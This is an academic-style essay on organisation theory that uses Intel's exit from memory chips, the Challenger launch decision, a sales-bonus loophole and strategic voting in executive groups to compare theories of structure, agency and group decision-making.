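In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three kinds of pressure make organisations in the same field become so alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law or from someone the organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure arises when managers who don't know what to do copy a firm that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from shared professional training. DiMaggio and Powell distinguished all three from market competition, which can also make firms alike by driving out the ones that differ.

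Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) looked for outside pressure by comparing early and late adopters of civil service rules among American cities between 1880 and 1935. At first, a city's own characteristics, such as its size and share of immigrants, predicted whether it adopted the rules. Later they predicted very little, which suggests that cities had begun adopting the rules because a proper city was expected to have them.

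But managers also copy practices because they work. In the summer of 1980 Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, learned that Intel's yield, the percentage of chips that come out usable, was far below its competitors'. According to Lécuyer, Intel began bringing in Japanese quality methods in 1981, and engineers who visited Japanese plants from late 1983 found yields of around 90 percent. By mid-1984 Intel had doubled its average yield to 50 percent, although its equipment still stood idle about four-fifths of the time. Managers who measure results this way are probably learning rather than conforming. Conformity is a better explanation when nobody checks whether the new practice helps, or when a firm keeps it after finding that it doesn't help.

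### How Intel left memory chips

Intel is the best-known case of a company that changed its main business before its leaders had decided to. Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded it in 1968, and its first big success was in DRAMs, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is using. Rumelt recounts in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from over 80 percent in the 1970s to 2 or 3 percent by 1984. This was mainly because Japanese firms sold good chips for less. By then DRAMs made up about 5 percent of Intel's sales and consistently lost money. Meanwhile, Intel's microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, had gone from a sideline to a product in short supply after IBM chose one for its personal computer.

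Intel's factories could not make everything customers wanted. Chips are made on silicon discs called wafers, and Intel's rule was to give capacity to the products with the highest profit margin per wafer. Suppose a wafer of microprocessors earns a profit of $2,000, a wafer of memory chips earns $500, and a factory can process 1,000 wafers a week. If customers will buy 700 wafers' worth of microprocessors, the planner gives the other 300 to memory. When demand for microprocessors rises to 900, memory gets 100. The planner has cut memory production by two-thirds without considering whether Intel should leave the memory business.

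Robert Burgelman, a management scholar who studied Intel for twelve years, told this story in *Fading Memories* (1994). He argued that middle managers in effect chose to leave the DRAM market by giving capacity to microprocessors in 1983 and 1984, and that Moore and Andrew Grove, who ran the company together, endorsed the choice later. Stanford's business school (1996) reported that many top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company after it had lost nearly all of that market. The rule covered factories but not the research budget. Memory took a third of all research spending when it brought in only 4 percent of sales, according to the consulting firm Innosight's summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article.

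The sources differ on when the top managers decided to leave DRAMs, but all their dates fall after the shift in the factories. In Burgelman's teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005), the managers still faced the question at the end of 1984. Lécuyer writes that in November 1984 Moore and Grove decided not to produce a newly designed DRAM, stopped investing in the technology entirely, and announced a year later that Intel would stop supplying DRAMs. Grove's memoir, quoted in Commoncog's *Intel’s Near Death Moment*, describes a slower process. In the middle of 1985, he asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out, and Moore said the successor would get Intel out of memories. Even after that, Grove let the memory group finish developing a product that he knew Intel would not sell.

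Grove's account of Intel's delay in leaving the memory business is a good example of what Selznick meant. Intel's engineers had always tried out new techniques on memory chips because they were easier to test. By 1985 the belief that memories were the company's "technology drivers" had become, in Grove's words, as strong as a religious dogma, and he found it impossible to discuss rationally. Sales staff were just as sure that customers would leave a supplier without a full product range. When Intel finally told its customers it was dropping memories, most had already found other suppliers, and some remarked that the decision had taken a long time.

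An individualist can explain nearly all of this through particular people, since somebody wrote the rule and others kept it. Lécuyer names two managers, Eugene Flath and Willard Kauffman, who decided in 1983 to devote the factories to the most advanced and profitable chips and to have Japanese firms make the oldest ones. Moore and Grove backed the policy, even if they had not seen where it led. Someone also has to maintain such a rule, and Burgelman, Snihur and Thomas (2023), in *Strategy-making and organizational evolution*, give the chief executive a role in maintaining and updating the conditions under which a firm's projects compete. Even with the rule in place, Grove had to move the head of the memory business to another post and order his replacement to get out of memories.

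On the structural view, other people in these posts would have done much the same. Grove asked Moore nearly this question, and Moore answered without hesitation that a stranger would make the same choice. Most American chipmakers left the DRAM market in 1985, under different leaders. So Intel would probably have left too, whoever ran it, although a newcomer with no attachment to memory chips might have taken it out a year or two earlier. The rule for dividing up Intel's factories also seems to have mattered more than the planners who applied it. If the rule had been based on each product's importance in the official strategy, the same planners would have kept making memory chips.

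Someone who thinks companies are agents could also cite Intel in support. On this reading, Intel wanted profit, the wafer rule was part of how it pursued profit, and its leaders were wrong about what the company was doing. But this makes it hard to say what Intel believed. Its official strategy and research budget were those of a memory company, while its factories were becoming those of a microprocessor company, and for some time no procedure reconciled the two.

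Burgelman does not think that structure always prevails. He compares early Intel to an ecology in which projects compete for resources, but he thinks that Intel later, when Grove was chief executive, was a rare firm whose leader set an aim and got everyone to pursue it. Mollona (2017), in *How visible is the visible hand of top management in strategic renewals*, finds the theory vague about what top managers contribute to such a change. In the simulation he built to study this, a firm shifts money towards the more profitable business only gradually, because Burgelman had reported that Intel kept putting large sums into its old business after the newer one was clearly doing better.

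### The seal on the space shuttle's boosters

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters in segments for NASA, the American space agency. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the secondary ring was a backup in case the primary one failed.

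The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. The engineers investigated and judged the joint safe to fly. After more damage in February 1984, they calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and tests showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, soot got past a primary ring. On a flight that April, gas burned through a primary ring in another kind of joint and damaged the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for each flight that followed.

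On the evening before the Challenger launch, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the rings on the January 1985 flight. Mulloy and his colleague George Hardy attacked the recommendation during a conference call. The engineers' own charts showed that soot had also got past a ring at 75 degrees, so the link with cold looked weak. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation.

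In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's rules. She had begun her research expecting something closer to what most people conclude from this story, that managers under schedule pressure knowingly took a gamble. Each time the engineers saw a sign of danger, they formally recorded it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return then became evidence for the next review. What had counted as a fault in 1981 was within the expected range by 1985. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

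She thought two features of the organisation kept the process going. NASA had tight budgets and schedules and expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, so a well-founded hunch about cold weather counted for little on the night of the call. Information was also scattered among many offices. Senior officials saw short summaries in which the problem looked settled, and few people had followed all the damage from the beginning.

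The conference call is the strongest evidence for the individualist view. Named managers overrode named engineers who had told them what might happen. Hardy had said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so if Thiokol had stood by its engineers, the launch would very probably have been postponed. McDonald worked within the same culture and still refused to sign, which makes it hard to believe that everyone in Lund's place would have given way.

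The years before the call fit Vaughan's account better. Hardy managed the boosters when NASA accepted the first ring damage in 1981, and Mulloy, who replaced him the following year, continued to accept it. Boisjoly and his colleagues had themselves approved earlier flights with damaged rings. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people, after insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Most of the managers had changed by then, but investigators saw clear parallels with Challenger.

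Structure therefore explains quite well why NASA was flying with a joint its engineers knew was faulty, but less well why it launched that particular morning. A delay might have saved the crew, because Thiokol was already working on a better joint and the next day could have been warmer. This doesn't settle whether Mason, Lund or Mulloy deserves blame, or whether a court should have punished Thiokol.

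### Few firms and few failures

Selection cannot explain much about the shuttle. NASA had no competitor that could replace it, and Thiokol was its only supplier of boosters, so no safer organisation was going to drive either out. The same problem arises in any industry with few firms. If 5 percent of firms fail each year, an industry with a thousand firms loses fifty a year, and researchers may learn something about what the market rewards from what those fifty have in common. An industry with three firms loses one about every seven years, and bad luck could easily explain that failure.

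Large companies can also protect themselves from market selection. Burgelman points out that a company with several businesses may shield a weak one from the competition it would face on its own, as Intel did when its other chips paid for its memory business. He thinks large firms can to some extent replace market selection with selection inside the company, where projects compete for money and factories. Managers design the terms of that competition, which gives them more influence than Hannan and Freeman's theory allows.

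Some firms also change a great deal when they have to. Intel lost money for eighteen months in 1985 and 1986 and came close to bankruptcy. Craig Barrett, its new head of manufacturing, closed eight factories, laid off nearly 5,000 people and spent years making the remaining plants more reliable. By the early 1990s they were as productive as those of its main Japanese competitors, and by 1992 Intel was the world's largest chipmaker. Lécuyer also credits a trade agreement, a lawsuit over copied software and a stronger yen with giving Intel time to recover. American steelmakers and Xerox similarly survived by adopting Japanese methods.

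Hannan and Freeman can accept such cases, because they claimed that changing a firm's core is dangerous, not that it is impossible. Intel is famous partly because it survived, while Synertek, another Silicon Valley chipmaker, went bankrupt in the same slump. Testing their claim would require comparing the failure rate of all firms that attempted a similar change, including forgotten ones, with that of similar firms that carried on as before. The comparison would still be difficult, because firms tend to attempt drastic changes when they are already in trouble.

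## Theories that join structure and agency

Intel's rule for dividing up its factories shaped what the planners did, but managers had written the rule and could have changed it. Several social theorists think organisations always work roughly this way, so they see little point in asking whether structure or agency decides. They disagree about how the two affect each other over time. A sales bonus is useful for comparing their theories because firms often introduce one, find that staff are exploiting it, and then change it.

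### A bonus and its loophole

Suppose a manufacturer has 40 salespeople on fixed salaries. From January, it also pays each salesperson $2,000 for every quarter in which she records at least $300,000 of orders. One of them has a good winter and a poor spring.

| | January to March | April to June | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders when customers placed them | $340,000 | $260,000 | $2,000 |
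| Orders when she records them | $300,000 | $300,000 | $4,000 |

A salesperson doubles her bonus by leaving $40,000 of March orders unrecorded until April, although the firm sells nothing extra. Her colleagues learn to do the same. Customers complain about late deliveries, and the following January the firm replaces the bonus with a commission of half a percent on every order, so the recording date no longer affects pay.

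Real firms have had similar trouble. *Loopholes* describes a large food company that paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and falsified dates on invoices. *Incentive Life-cycles*, a study of a Polish commercial bank's outlets over 13 months, describes how staff with more experience of a new incentive scheme learned both to sell more under it and to exploit it.

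### Rules that exist only in use

Giddens, in *The Constitution of Society* (1984), defined agency by what people can do, not what they intend. Someone is the agent of an event if she could have acted differently at any stage of it. Structure, for him, consists of rules and resources. It exists only when people use it and, between uses, in their memories, so he rejected the common picture of structure as resembling the girders of a building. A person who speaks English uses its grammar to make a sentence and, without meaning to, helps to preserve that grammar. Giddens called this the duality of structure, because structure is both the means and a result of people's actions.

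On this view, the bonus scheme is only a document until staff record orders with it in mind, a clerk adds up the orders and the sales manager approves the payments. Giddens regarded a written rule as an interpretation of what people do, which can differ from what they actually do. By the summer, the salespeople are following an unwritten rule of saving any orders above the target for the next quarter. New recruits may learn it by watching and find it hard to put into words, as people often do with practical knowledge.

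Their conduct also has effects they don't intend. The sales manager sees that nearly everyone reaches the target, concludes that the scheme is working and renews it, so the staff have helped to preserve the scheme by exploiting it. Giddens thought that much of social life continues through loops like this one, and that people in the right positions sometimes notice a loop and try to control it. In *Organisation as Reflexive Structuration*, a translation of a 1997 article, Ortmann, Sydow and Windeler (2023) treat this deliberate control as what makes something an organisation. A firm's managers think about its rules and try to formalise them, though they never fully control the results. The sales director does this when she writes the new commission scheme, and her staff will in turn find their own ways of using it.

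Giddens also held that people in a weak position nearly always have some way to influence those above them. The salespeople, for example, cannot set their own pay, but only they know when a customer really placed an order.

### Habits of judgement

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu located more of structure inside people. His term "habitus" means the lasting habits of perception and judgement that people acquire from their upbringing, schooling and work, mostly without noticing. A salesman who spent ten years on commission elsewhere may see at once that the end of the quarter matters, and see nothing wrong with changing a date. A colleague who used to be a nurse, and recorded times exactly because patients depended on it, may never consider it. If the firm hires mostly people like the salesman, the practice can spread without anyone suggesting it. Some of them may even keep saving orders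 for a while under the new commission, though they gain nothing by it.

*Reconciling structure and agency in strategy-as-practice research* (Elbasha and Wright, 2017) describes a study by Linda Rouleau in which something like habitus affected how managers worked. Middle managers who had to explain a change of strategy drew on their own cultural background to adapt what they said, depending on whether their listeners were francophone or anglophone.

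Habitus resembles the filter through which Hambrick and Mason thought executives see the world, but Bourdieu put more weight on social position. Habitus explains why people with similar histories act alike better than it explains why one of them stops doing so. In *Sketches From a Sociologist's Career*, Scambler thinks Margaret Archer's theory leaves people more freedom than Bourdieu's.

### Separating structure and action by date

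Archer developed her theory by studying schools. In an interview, *Contributions to realist social theory* (Archer and Morgan, 2020), she recalls that in the 1960s the French and English education systems had the same parts, such as schools, teachers and students, but they were organised differently. In France, control was centralised, so most changes had to go through national politics and came in bursts. In England, teachers and outside groups could make small changes all the time. To explain the difference, she had to find out what existed before the people who built each system began their work.

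Margaret Archer analyses the history of a social structure as a cycle. At a time she calls T1, an existing structure shapes people's situations. Between T2 and T3, people act and struggle with each other. By T4, they have either changed the structure, which she calls morphogenesis, or left it as it was, which she calls morphostasis. Structure and people depend on each other throughout, but a researcher can study them separately because the old structure comes before the actions that change it and the new one comes after them.

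In the example, the structure in January includes the bonus, the sales territories and the rules about who may change anyone's pay. It gives people different interests. Salespeople whose orders vary from quarter to quarter gain most from moving order dates, those who always sell $400,000 gain nothing, and the factory manager deals with the rush every April. From February to November, the salespeople move their orders, the factory manager complains and the sales director defends the scheme she designed. In December they settle on a commission, and a new cycle begins. The people have changed too, which Archer calls double morphogenesis. Under a commission, a salesperson's interests depend on whether their territory is rich or poor, so colleagues who used to cover for each other may now be rivals.

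Archer recommends working backwards. A researcher would start from the new commission, ask who did what, with or against whom, and then ask what situation had given those people their motives. Factions can play a large part in this account. *Margaret Archer on social change* (2014) explains that the people who interact in the middle of the cycle have group identities as well as interests, and try to get results that favour both.

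### Coleman's diagram

The American sociologist James Coleman was mainly interested in how the actions of many people combine. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), he drew a diagram that starts with a social condition, goes down to the individuals it affects, across to what they do, and back up to a social outcome. He used it to criticise Weber's argument that Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, that these values made them diligent and willing to break with tradition in their work, and that this helped to bring about capitalism. Coleman thought Weber said almost nothing about how the last step happened. A large number of diligent people is not enough to make a capitalist economy, because it needs both workers and employers, and something has to bring people into each of these positions and keep them there.

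In the bonus example, too, the interesting step is the one from individual actions to their combined outcome. Nobody notices if one salesperson moves $40,000 of orders from March to 1 April, but if all 40 do it, $1.6 million of orders moves. A factory that makes $1.1 million of goods a week will be short of work at the end of March and then start April with an extra week and a half of it. Customers therefore wait, although no salesperson wanted them to. The delay cannot be worked out from the salespeople's conduct alone, because the same conduct would have delayed nobody if the factory had kept a large stock. Coleman compared the arrangements that turn actions into outcomes to the rules of a game.

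Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, adds an arrow to the diagram to show how people's actions change each other's situations before any final outcome. He illustrates this with a study of the *US News* law school rankings. Most deans at first thought the rankings were incompetent and harmful, but applicants used them, so the deans had to care about them. Employers then began to use them too, or people believed they did, which put more pressure on the deans. Something similar could happen in the sales office. If the manager raises the target because nearly everyone reaches it, a salesperson who has been recording her orders honestly may start missing it and decide to copy the others.

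Coleman described his position as a special variant of methodological individualism, but he did not insist that every explanation go down to individuals. He thought an explanation was deep enough if it told someone how to intervene. Once the firm knows that the quarterly target makes dates valuable, it can stop the practice without finding out what each salesperson is like. Ylikoski argues that people who reject individualism can also use the diagram as a tool for thinking, since the actors in it can be departments or whole firms.

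### Does Giddens fuse structure and agency?

Margaret Archer's main charge against Giddens is that he fuses structure and agency, which she calls central conflation. If a rule exists only while people are using it, one can never separate the rule from the people to ask how much each contributed. Edwards, in *Institutional Theory*, quotes her complaint that this eliminates questions of relative independence, causal influence and precedence in time "at a stroke". Robert Archer brought the same charge against organisation theorists in Ackroyd and Fleetwood's *Realist Perspectives on Management and Organisations* (2000). He also found Giddens's claim that structure always both constrains and enables people unhelpful, because structure constrains some people much more than others. Under a bonus scheme, for example, a new recruit with a poor territory has far fewer options than the sales director.

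Critics have also attacked Margaret Archer from the individualist side. The philosopher Peter Manicas asked why structure should count as a cause if it has effects only through people. Archer replied that the wires in her house are not solely responsible for her lights, because there is also a national grid. Her reply works against the view that the salespeople make up the bonus scheme as they go along. An individualist could still answer that the equivalent of the grid in a company is just more people.

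Giddens replied to Archer in 1990 that structure and action both consist of human activity and so cannot be two separate things, except from the point of view of a particular person in a situation. That exception applies to a recruit who joins in March and finds the scheme already there. Giddens also accepted that structures can extend far beyond any one person's control, so he can agree that the scheme existed before she did anything and affected what she did. Stephen Barley and Pamela Tolbert, who used his theory to study institutions, conceded in 1997 that an institution must exist before an action if researchers are to study its effect on the action. They considered this a problem of research method and saw no need to change their view of what structure is. Edwards thinks they sidestepped the question, but their concession is enough for explaining the bonus, because the researcher mainly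 needs to get the dates right.

The sociologist Rob Stones conceded more in what he calls strong structuration theory. As Elbasha and Wright explain, he divides the process into external structures, structures inside the person, her action, and its outcomes. The structures inside her are her general dispositions, which are much like habitus, and her knowledge of her particular position. External structures exist independently of her, and she cannot resist some of them at all. Others only feel irresistible, and she could resist them if she had enough power, understood them well enough and could stand back from what she was doing. For example, a salesperson may feel she has to move her orders because everyone does, when nobody would mind if she stopped. Stones keeps the idea that people reproduce structure by using it, but he largely gives up Giddens's claim that structure exists only in use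 and in memory.

Suppose a firm's bonus scheme has a clause that lets it reclaim bonuses on cancelled orders, and no salesperson has read it. A payroll clerk applies the clause, and a salesperson loses $2,000. Archer can point out that the clause affected someone who had never used it or heard of it. Giddens can answer that the clerk used it. They agree on the facts, and researchers from either side would interview the clerk, but they still disagree about where a structure exists and how it affects people. In *Working Relationships. A Meta-View on Structure and Agency*, Weik (2006) argues that neither Giddens nor Bourdieu has escaped these problems.

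Archer's dates are also imprecise. The salespeople's habit of saving orders became normal at some point in the spring, and it is hard to say whether it was still interaction by then or already a new structure. What counts as structure also depends on where the researcher starts. The scheme is part of the structure if the account begins in January, but the result of the sales director's action if it begins the previous October, when she designed the scheme. *Morphogenesis in Complex Adaptive Sociocultural Systems* (2026) argues that Archer separates structures from people more sharply than she can defend. It recommends returning to the work of the sociologist Walter Buckley, from whom she took the idea of morphogenesis, as a middle path between her and Giddens.

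### Prediction and method

Archer comes closest to making a prediction. She expects stability when an organisation's structure and culture support each other, and conflict and change when they don't. On her account, a firm that pays staff for volume but teaches them to put delivery promises first should see conflict and change. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well structure and culture fit before knowing the outcome. Otherwise, they could count any scheme that lasted as a good fit. Giddens is less helpful here because he holds that people who use a rule may reproduce or alter it, but doesn't say which to expect.

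Jensen and Meckling's simpler theory better predicts how salespeople respond to the bonus. It predicts that those who have passed $300,000, or have no hope of reaching it, will hold orders back, while those just short of it will bring orders forward. It also predicts that both groups will stop shifting orders once the firm pays a flat commission. But it doesn't predict late deliveries unless someone also looks at the factory.

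The theories have a mixed record in research on how managers make strategy. Elbasha and Wright examined ten studies that used Giddens's theory and found that all but one looked at structure only inside the organisation. They report that many researchers had to borrow from other theories to fill in what Giddens left out. Herepath applied Archer's cycle to the Welsh National Health Service. She concluded that it suits researchers who take an active part in what they study, but that it misses nuances in how people deal with each other.

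They are more useful for dividing up the work of explanation. Coleman's diagram separates questions that different theories answer. The terms of the scheme explain what each salesperson stood to gain. One salesperson's history may explain why she moved her orders when a colleague didn't. The change to a commission may need a third explanation, perhaps a bargain between sales and production. Archer's advice to keep going back also helps researchers avoid starting their accounts too late. An account of Intel's exit from memory chips that began with Grove's conversation with Moore in 1985 would give the two men most of the credit and miss the rule that had already moved the factories to other products. But Burgelman found that rule without Archer's help, and a careful historian probably would too.

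None of this shows how much each part mattered. Measuring that would take a comparison. The manufacturer could introduce its bonus in half of its sales offices, chosen at random. If staff began saving orders in nearly all of those offices and in none of the others, regardless of who was in charge, the bonus would explain most of the practice. If staff saved orders only under certain managers, and staff in other offices with the bonus began doing so when those managers moved there, the managers would explain more.

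## Do members control what the group decides?

List and Pettit's case for group agents depends on members saying what they think. In the launch example, A thinks the product is safe and will sell, B thinks it is safe but won't sell, and C thinks it will sell but isn't safe. If they vote separately on safety and sales, a majority says yes to each, and the firm launches a product that B and C oppose. This is the discursive dilemma. But B can foresee this result and easily prevent it by voting that the product is unsafe, even though she thinks it is safe.

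### Voting against one's own opinion

Suppose B cares mainly about preventing the launch. She then votes that the product is unsafe, although she believes it is safe.

| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | |
| Executive B | No (really thinks yes) | No | |
| Executive C | No | Yes | |
| Majority | No | Yes | No launch |

One false vote is enough to stop the launch. B doesn't need to know how the others will vote, because under this procedure a vote against safety can never make a launch more likely. C could also have stopped the launch by voting that the product won't sell.

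Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, concludes from cases like this that individuals control the group's decisions. List and Pettit emphasise that the same opinions lead to different decisions under different procedures, so the group itself seems to contribute something. Moen replies that people vote differently when the procedure changes, and that their votes depend on whether they care most about the decision or about the reasons for it.

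| What B and C care about most | If the executives vote on the two conditions | If they vote on the launch itself |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | No launch (B and C misreport) | No launch (B and C are honest) |
| The reasons | Launch (B and C are honest) | Launch (B and C misreport) |

Both procedures give the same result in each row, so Moen thinks the members' preferences, rather than the procedure, determine the result.

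The top row is convincing, but the bottom row is much less so. In the bottom right-hand case, B votes to launch a product she expects to fail, so that the firm will officially regard it as safe. But the firm would then also officially expect it to sell, which she doesn't believe. Her vote would affect the firm's official view of the conditions only if the firm had a rule for inferring that view from its launch decision. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List define a vote on the conclusion as one that leaves the conditions undecided, so B would gain nothing by misreporting. They do agree with Moen's top row, finding that the two procedures give the same decision when members care only about the decision.

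False votes also distort the firm's official reasons for its decision. If only B lies, the firm officially adopts C's opinion, that the product is unsafe but would sell. If only C lies, it adopts B's opinion, that the product is safe but won't sell. The liar gets the decision they wanted, but for a reason they disagree with, and may regret it later. After B's lie, for example, the firm might spend a year improving the safety of a product that B already thought was safe.

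### Choosing what to vote on

The result also depends on who chooses the questions the executives vote on. If A chairs the meeting, she can get her launch by putting the two conditions to the vote, whereas B could stop it as chair by calling a vote on the launch itself. Moen (*Groups as fictional agents*, 2023) argues that an observer who credits such results to the group's own reasoning will overlook the chair. The chair can also choose different conditions. If B knows that two of the three executives doubt the factory will be ready by October, she can propose that the firm launch only if it is.

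Strategic voting can cancel out agenda control. A's choice of questions gets her the launch only if B and C answer honestly, and once B is willing to lie about safety, A gains nothing from being chair. So Moen's claim that individuals control the decision doesn't mean that any one of them does. Here the two opponents, who form a majority, control it together.

Nearly every procedure is open to this kind of manipulation. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes, the only procedure nobody can manipulate is a dictatorship. Dietrich and List proved a similar result for votes on connected questions. They distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote, which depends only on the procedure, from the incentive to do it, which also depends on what the members want. Their theorem shows that the opportunity nearly always exists somewhere, but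 not how often anyone has a reason to take it.

### Beliefs that no member holds

Strategic voting can also give a group a belief that every member knows to be false. Moen gives the example of a political party with three members, all of whom accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet. The party will support cutting emissions if it accepts three claims: that greenhouse gases warm the planet, that the cuts would not harm the economy, and that they would not intolerably harm individual liberty. Two members oppose the cuts, so they vote against all three claims, and the party officially denies global warming as a result.

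List and Pettit have trouble with this case because they use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for agency. On this test, something is an agent if we can best predict what it does by assuming that it has mostly true beliefs and acts on them to get what it wants. The evidence for warming is easy to find, so an observer who treats the party as an agent would expect the party to accept it. The party doesn't, because its members, whom List and Pettit describe as a group's "eyes and ears", are deliberately misinforming it. Moen thinks only someone who looks at the members can explain this.

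That is a little too strong, since people also deny inconvenient facts. An observer who knew the party disliked emission cuts might well guess that it would reject the science, as a person might. The observer would go wrong later, by expecting the party to act as if it believed what it said. A man who has talked himself out of believing in climate change may buy a house on a low-lying coast, but if the party has to choose between two headquarters sites, one of them likely to flood as the sea rises, its members will quietly pick the other.

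Moen's argument in *Redundant Group Agency* also assumes that groups, unlike people, consist of many agents. Moen accepts that if people did too, and we could still successfully treat each person as one agent, we might be justified in treating groups the same way. Some philosophers and computer scientists do think that a mind consists of parts that behave like agents. Moen rejects this, and it does seem hard to find a part of the brain that votes against its own opinion to get the result it wants.

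### Members who care about the reasons

List and Pettit's best reply draws on Dietrich and List's work on incentives. Suppose B cares most that the firm is right about safety and sales. If the executives vote on these conditions, she has no motive to lie, because the firm adopts the majority's view on each and an honest vote is the best way to get it to share hers. The same is true of C. The firm then launches the product even though two of the three executives oppose it and all three understand the procedure.

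Moen answers that B and C still got what they cared about most, so their preferences explain the launch. But one can find a preference to fit whatever they do. They voted honestly, so one can say that they cared most about the reasons, but if they had lied, one could have said that they cared most about the launch. Their preferences explain why they voted honestly. To explain why the firm launched a product that most members opposed, one also has to mention the procedure, unless B and C would have voted for the launch directly too, which is the doubtful case in the bottom row of the table.

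Moen concedes that if members wanted only to answer every question truthfully, whatever the consequences, the group's views would depend on its procedure, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. But Moen doubts that groups can get their members to behave like this. List and Pettit suggest building a culture in which people approve of honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones, though they admit that this is difficult. Moen points out that it works only if members know each other's real opinions, want each other's approval, and give that approval for honesty. The last condition fails when, for example, B's lie gives C the result he wanted, because C then has no reason to reproach B.

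So much depends on how often people in firms misreport their opinions, and the philosophers offer little evidence on that. It probably varies with the question. A head of engineering who calls a product unsafe after it passed her own department's safety tests will have to explain herself to the people who ran them, but almost anyone can skew a sales forecast. It probably also varies with the firm, since people argued much more openly in some of the computer firms Eisenhardt and Bourgeois studied than in others.

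Pettit's preferred procedure is less vulnerable to secret lies, because members see the contradiction in their votes and discuss how to remove it. Moen thinks this discussion is bargaining, with each member working out the best result she can get now that she knows what the others think. In the launch example, B and C would discover that they both oppose the launch. They could then agree to reverse the vote on either safety or sales, without much minding which. The firm's final position might match nobody's original set of opinions, but the individual executives would have done all the reasoning behind it.

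### Opening the black box

In *Explaining collective agency*, Corver (2025) argues that what the members involved in a decision believe and intend should be the main evidence of what the company believes and intends. Corver defends the idea that companies can be agents, but rejects the black box view held by many of its other defenders, who think an observer can ignore what goes on inside a company much as we ignore each other's brain cells.

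This seems a good way to deal with lies like B's. Someone who has read only the minutes will conclude that the firm believes its product is unsafe, but someone who knows that B lied has reason to doubt that it does, and will be less surprised if the firm sells the same design to another manufacturer the following year. Cases like Moen's party may then show only that official statements are poor evidence of a group's beliefs. But looking inside the group also creates a problem for Corver's side, because an observer who knows what A, B and C think, what they want and how they vote can predict the decision without asking what the firm believes.

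Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, draws a different lesson from the impossibility theorem than List and Pettit do. We can find out what a person intends by asking her, without knowing anything about her brain. Flanagan argues that a group cannot give such first-person testimony, so we can identify its intention only by applying a rule to its members' attitudes, such as the rule that a majority of the board decides. List and Pettit assume that group agents are rational and infer that no such rule always determines what a group thinks. Flanagan keeps the rule and concludes that groups are sometimes irrational.

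Pettit could answer that a company's spokesperson does testify for it. But we have to know that she has the authority to speak, and that authority also depends on a rule about whose word counts. Flanagan's conclusion fits some ordinary cases well. For example, when majorities on a multi-judge court contradict each other, the judges don't usually take a further vote on which majority to overrule. The conclusion also gives the rule a large role, since two groups with the same members but different rules can have different intentions.

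### Same managers, different rule

Strategic voting matters much less when people vote yes or no on a single project. With only two possible outcomes, a manager who wants the project can't do better than vote for it. So these votes are useful for studying how a voting rule affects decisions when the members stay the same.

In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) mathematically derive a firm's preferences from its members' preferences and its rule for combining their decisions. Most research on business strategy instead treats a firm as one actor with one set of preferences. Marketing researchers who study families and purchasing committees have often assumed that a group's preferences are the average of its members'.

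In one example, two managers judge projects by their value x, which may be negative. The lenient manager's utility is 5 + x, so she favours any project that loses less than 5. The strict manager's utility is −5 + 3x, so he favours only projects worth more than about 1.7. Because both sometimes misjudge a project, the model adds a random error to each utility, and a manager approves if the total is above zero.

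1. Turn each manager's utility u, before the error, into a probability of approving the project. With the error distribution that Csaszar and Eklund use, this is 1/(1 + e^(−u)).
2. Combine the probabilities according to the firm's rule. If both managers must approve, multiply them. If either may approve, multiply the two probabilities of refusing and subtract the result from 1.
3. Find the utility that would make a single person approve the project equally often. If the firm approves with probability s, this is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s), and it counts as the firm's utility.

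For a project worth 2, this gives the following results.

| | Utility | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient manager | 7 | 99.9% |
| Strict manager | 1 | 73.1% |
| Firm, if both must approve | 1.0 | 73.0% |
| Firm, if either may approve | 8.3 | 99.98% |

The managers' average utility for the project is 4, and neither approval rule gives the firm a utility close to that. If both managers must approve, the firm's utility is roughly the lowest of three numbers: the lenient manager's utility, the strict manager's utility and the sum of the two. If either manager may approve, it is roughly the highest of the three. Under this second rule, the firm's utility can exceed both managers' utilities, because a project they both like, as they do this one, is rejected only if both misjudge it.

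Csaszar and Eklund then consider a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 10.

| | Utility of losing 10 | Utility of gaining 10 | Average | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient manager | −5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Strict manager | −35 | 25 | −5 | 0 |
| Firm, if both must approve | −40 | 15 | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| Firm, if either may approve | −5 | 40 | 17.5 | 4.4 |

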